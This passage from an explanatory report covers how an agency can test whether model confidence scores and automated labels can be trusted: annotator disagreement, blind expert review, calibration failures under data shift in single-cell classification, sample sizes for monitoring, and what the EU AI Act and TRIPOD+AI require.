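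Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) took a more moderate position in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*. They distinguish a model's confidence that its answer is right from its prediction of how people's labels vary, and argue that one set of probabilities can't represent both. They would use the model's probabilities for the variation and a separate component to predict errors. The distinction affects what the agency should do with a letter scored at 60%. If the model is unsure because it misunderstood the letter, one expert can settle it. If experts would split 60/40, asking one of them gives only one more opinion, and it may be better to send the letter to both teams.

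Measuring accuracy against the majority label is still reasonable for deciding whether to accept a label automatically, if the agency would have used the majority label. It becomes misleading when someone reads the score as a sign of how contested the letter is.

Current models are not very good at predicting disagreement, as Ibrahim and Zaki found on the politeness task. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested four smaller language models by having them label the emotions in 2,000 Reddit comments, 40 times each. The spread of a model's answers correlated only weakly with the spread of human labels, at 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for a classifier trained on the same kind of data. Isotonic regression brought three of the models' label distributions 12% to 14% closer to the human ones but moved the fourth further away. Each comment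 had only three to five annotators, so some of the gap is noise in the human labels.

Asking a model directly what share of annotators would choose a label seems to work better than repeatedly asking it for a label. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared the two methods in 120 settings, and the direct question matched the annotators more closely in over 90% of them. They also report that models trained to reason towards a single correct answer are worse at this task. These models came closer to the human distribution than conventional models in only 18% of comparisons on items that had split the annotators, but in 62% on randomly chosen items. The weakness is therefore mainly on contested items, which are the ones that matter here. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may differ.

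Collecting a few labels per item is practical for a test sample. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators, recommends at least 100 items with three annotations each. Models that passed with 300 items had usually passed with about 100. A sample of 100 is enough for that pass-or-fail decision, but not for a precise estimate of how often a model is wrong above a confidence threshold.

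### When the human labels may be wrong

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on annotation and criticizes the habit of treating disagreement as noise and consensus as truth. Annotators can also agree and still apply a category too narrowly. An agency that measures only how often a model agrees with them would then count the model's better labels as errors.

Liu and colleagues tested for this by comparing the codes that five language models and three human coders gave to teachers' messages. An education researcher with teaching experience, who had not taken part in the coding, saw two sets of codes for the same message in random order, without knowing who or what had produced them. She could prefer either set, or call both or neither adequate.

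The expert preferred human and model coding about equally, although the models did badly by the usual standard of overlap with human codes. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, the models' codes overlapped with the human ones by 0.30 on average, while the human coders overlapped with each other by 0.52. The expert expressed a preference in 515 of the 555 comparisons between a person and a model, and chose the human codes in 51.5% of those. The 95% interval for that share is 47.0% to 55.9%, so a modest preference in either direction is still possible.

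The even split is an average over very different models and codes. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders in 59% of comparisons, GPT-4o in 40% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37%. When only one side had assigned the code for English language skills, she endorsed it 61% of the time if a model had assigned it and 30% if a person had. For the code about adapting work to students' levels, she endorsed 27% of the models' assignments and 86% of the people's. Many of these figures rest on fewer than 20 comparisons, but they suggest that an agency should decide code by code which labels to automate.

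These results depend on a single expert, and another might have sided with the coders more often. A preference between two sets also doesn't give an error rate, because the preferred set may still contain mistakes. The method still suits the final step of a calibration test. When the model and the reference label differ, an expert who doesn't know which is which can decide between them. She should also see some items on which they agree, because reviewing only disagreements can raise the model's measured accuracy but never lower it.

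### When the data change

A calibration result applies only to data like the sample tested. In cell biology, for example, a result can fail to carry over to other data.

Single-cell sequencing measures the activity of thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells. To label the cells by type, researchers often train a classifier on a reference atlas, a large collection of cells that experts have already labeled, and apply it to their own data. But measurements vary with the instrument, the laboratory and the tissue preparation. Software can remove some of these differences, called batch effects, but rarely all of them.

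In *Uncertainty Quantification for Atlas-Level Cell Type Transfer*, Engelmann, Hetzel and colleagues (2022) trained five classifiers on a human lung atlas with 58 cell types. They tested each one on held-out cells from the same datasets and then on a dataset they had left out of training.

| Classifier | Accuracy, same datasets → left-out dataset | F1 score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep kernel learning | 96.9% → 94.7% | 0.977 → 0.945 | 0.003 → 0.014 |
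| Multi-output network, 3 parts | 96.4% → 94.3% | 0.972 → 0.929 | 0.003 → 0.005 |
| Multi-output network, 8 parts | 95.8% → 93.6% | 0.969 → 0.920 | 0.008 → 0.004 |
| Random forest | 92.0% → 87.9% | 0.955 → 0.817 | 0.096 → 0.130 |
| Nearest neighbors | 96.4% → 93.1% | 0.979 → 0.849 | 0.038 → 0.021 |

Every classifier became less accurate, but ECE rose for three and fell for two. The nearest-neighbors classifier, which labels a cell by its most similar cells in the atlas, had a much lower F1 score on the new data but a better ECE, so an agency that monitored only ECE would have seen an improvement. The classifier had probably been underconfident, so its lower accuracy was closer to its confidence scores.

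This test was also fairly easy, because the atlas builders had already included the left-out dataset when they corrected for batch effects. A new laboratory's data would not have been included in that correction.

New data may also contain a cell type that the classifier has never seen. The classifier will mislabel every such cell, so its confidence score is useful only if it is lower for those cells. Engelmann and colleagues removed three cell types from the training data to see whether uncertainty would reveal them. For ionocytes, a rare type, the nearest-neighbors classifier's confidence in its chosen label scored 12% on a measure of detection where 100% is perfect. The uncertainty from deep kernel learning scored 94%. A complaint model would face the same problem if customers began writing about a product recall and its list of topics didn't include recalls.

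Calibration can fail on some cell types even when the instrument stays the same. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Single-cell Label Transfer*, Khatri and Bonn (2022) trained a classifier on one set of blood cells and tested it on another. Both sets came from healthy people and were sequenced with the same company's technology. After correction for batch effects, the classifier labeled 84% of the second set correctly but only 12% of its CD8 T cells. It mistook the other 88% for CD4 T cells, a closely related type.

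They then used conformal prediction with a separate threshold for each cell type. On the calibration cells, error rates were even across types, as intended. On the second dataset, error rates were higher for CD8 T cells and natural killer cells. Most of these errors were empty sets, meaning that no cell type was plausible enough to include. An empty set would at least have shown a biologist that something was wrong, a warning that is absent when a workflow always accepts the top label.

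The agency therefore can't safely rely on scores alone to detect a shift. A sudden drop in the share of letters above the threshold is a useful warning, but on the empathy task Jev stayed confident while it was mostly wrong. The agency needs new reference labels whenever it changes the model or starts receiving letters from a new source, and it needs to check a random sample regularly in between. If 5% or more of accepted labels have become wrong, a monthly check of 59 accepted labels has at least a 95% chance of finding an error. One error is a reason to check more letters before concluding that the model has become less accurate, because a model that is wrong only 1% of the time will also produce at least one error in nearly half of these checks.

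### What the law and reporting guidelines require

Articles 13 to 15 of the European Union's AI Act address this subject for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Software that sorts complaint letters would probably not qualify.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. They must cover performance for particular groups of people, where appropriate, and information that helps users interpret the output, where applicable. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system can interpret its output correctly and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it.

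None of the three articles mentions calibration or sets a numerical standard for accuracy. A provider could probably satisfy Article 15 by declaring accuracy alone. If the system displays a confidence score, the duty to help users interpret its output arguably includes explaining what the score means, but the text doesn't say so explicitly. Article 15 also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which could eventually fill the gap.

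TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for reporting studies of clinical prediction models, is more explicit. Under it, researchers should specify how they evaluated a model's performance, and it names calibration as an example, alongside discrimination and clinical utility. They should also report confidence intervals, results for key subgroups and any recalibration. But the checklist covers only reporting and sets no maximum ECE or other pass mark, so a study can comply fully and still report poor calibration.

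A universal pass mark would be hard to justify, because the acceptable error rate depends on the consequences of an error. A rule could still require the agency to state its pass mark, sample size and confidence limit before it starts accepting labels unchecked.
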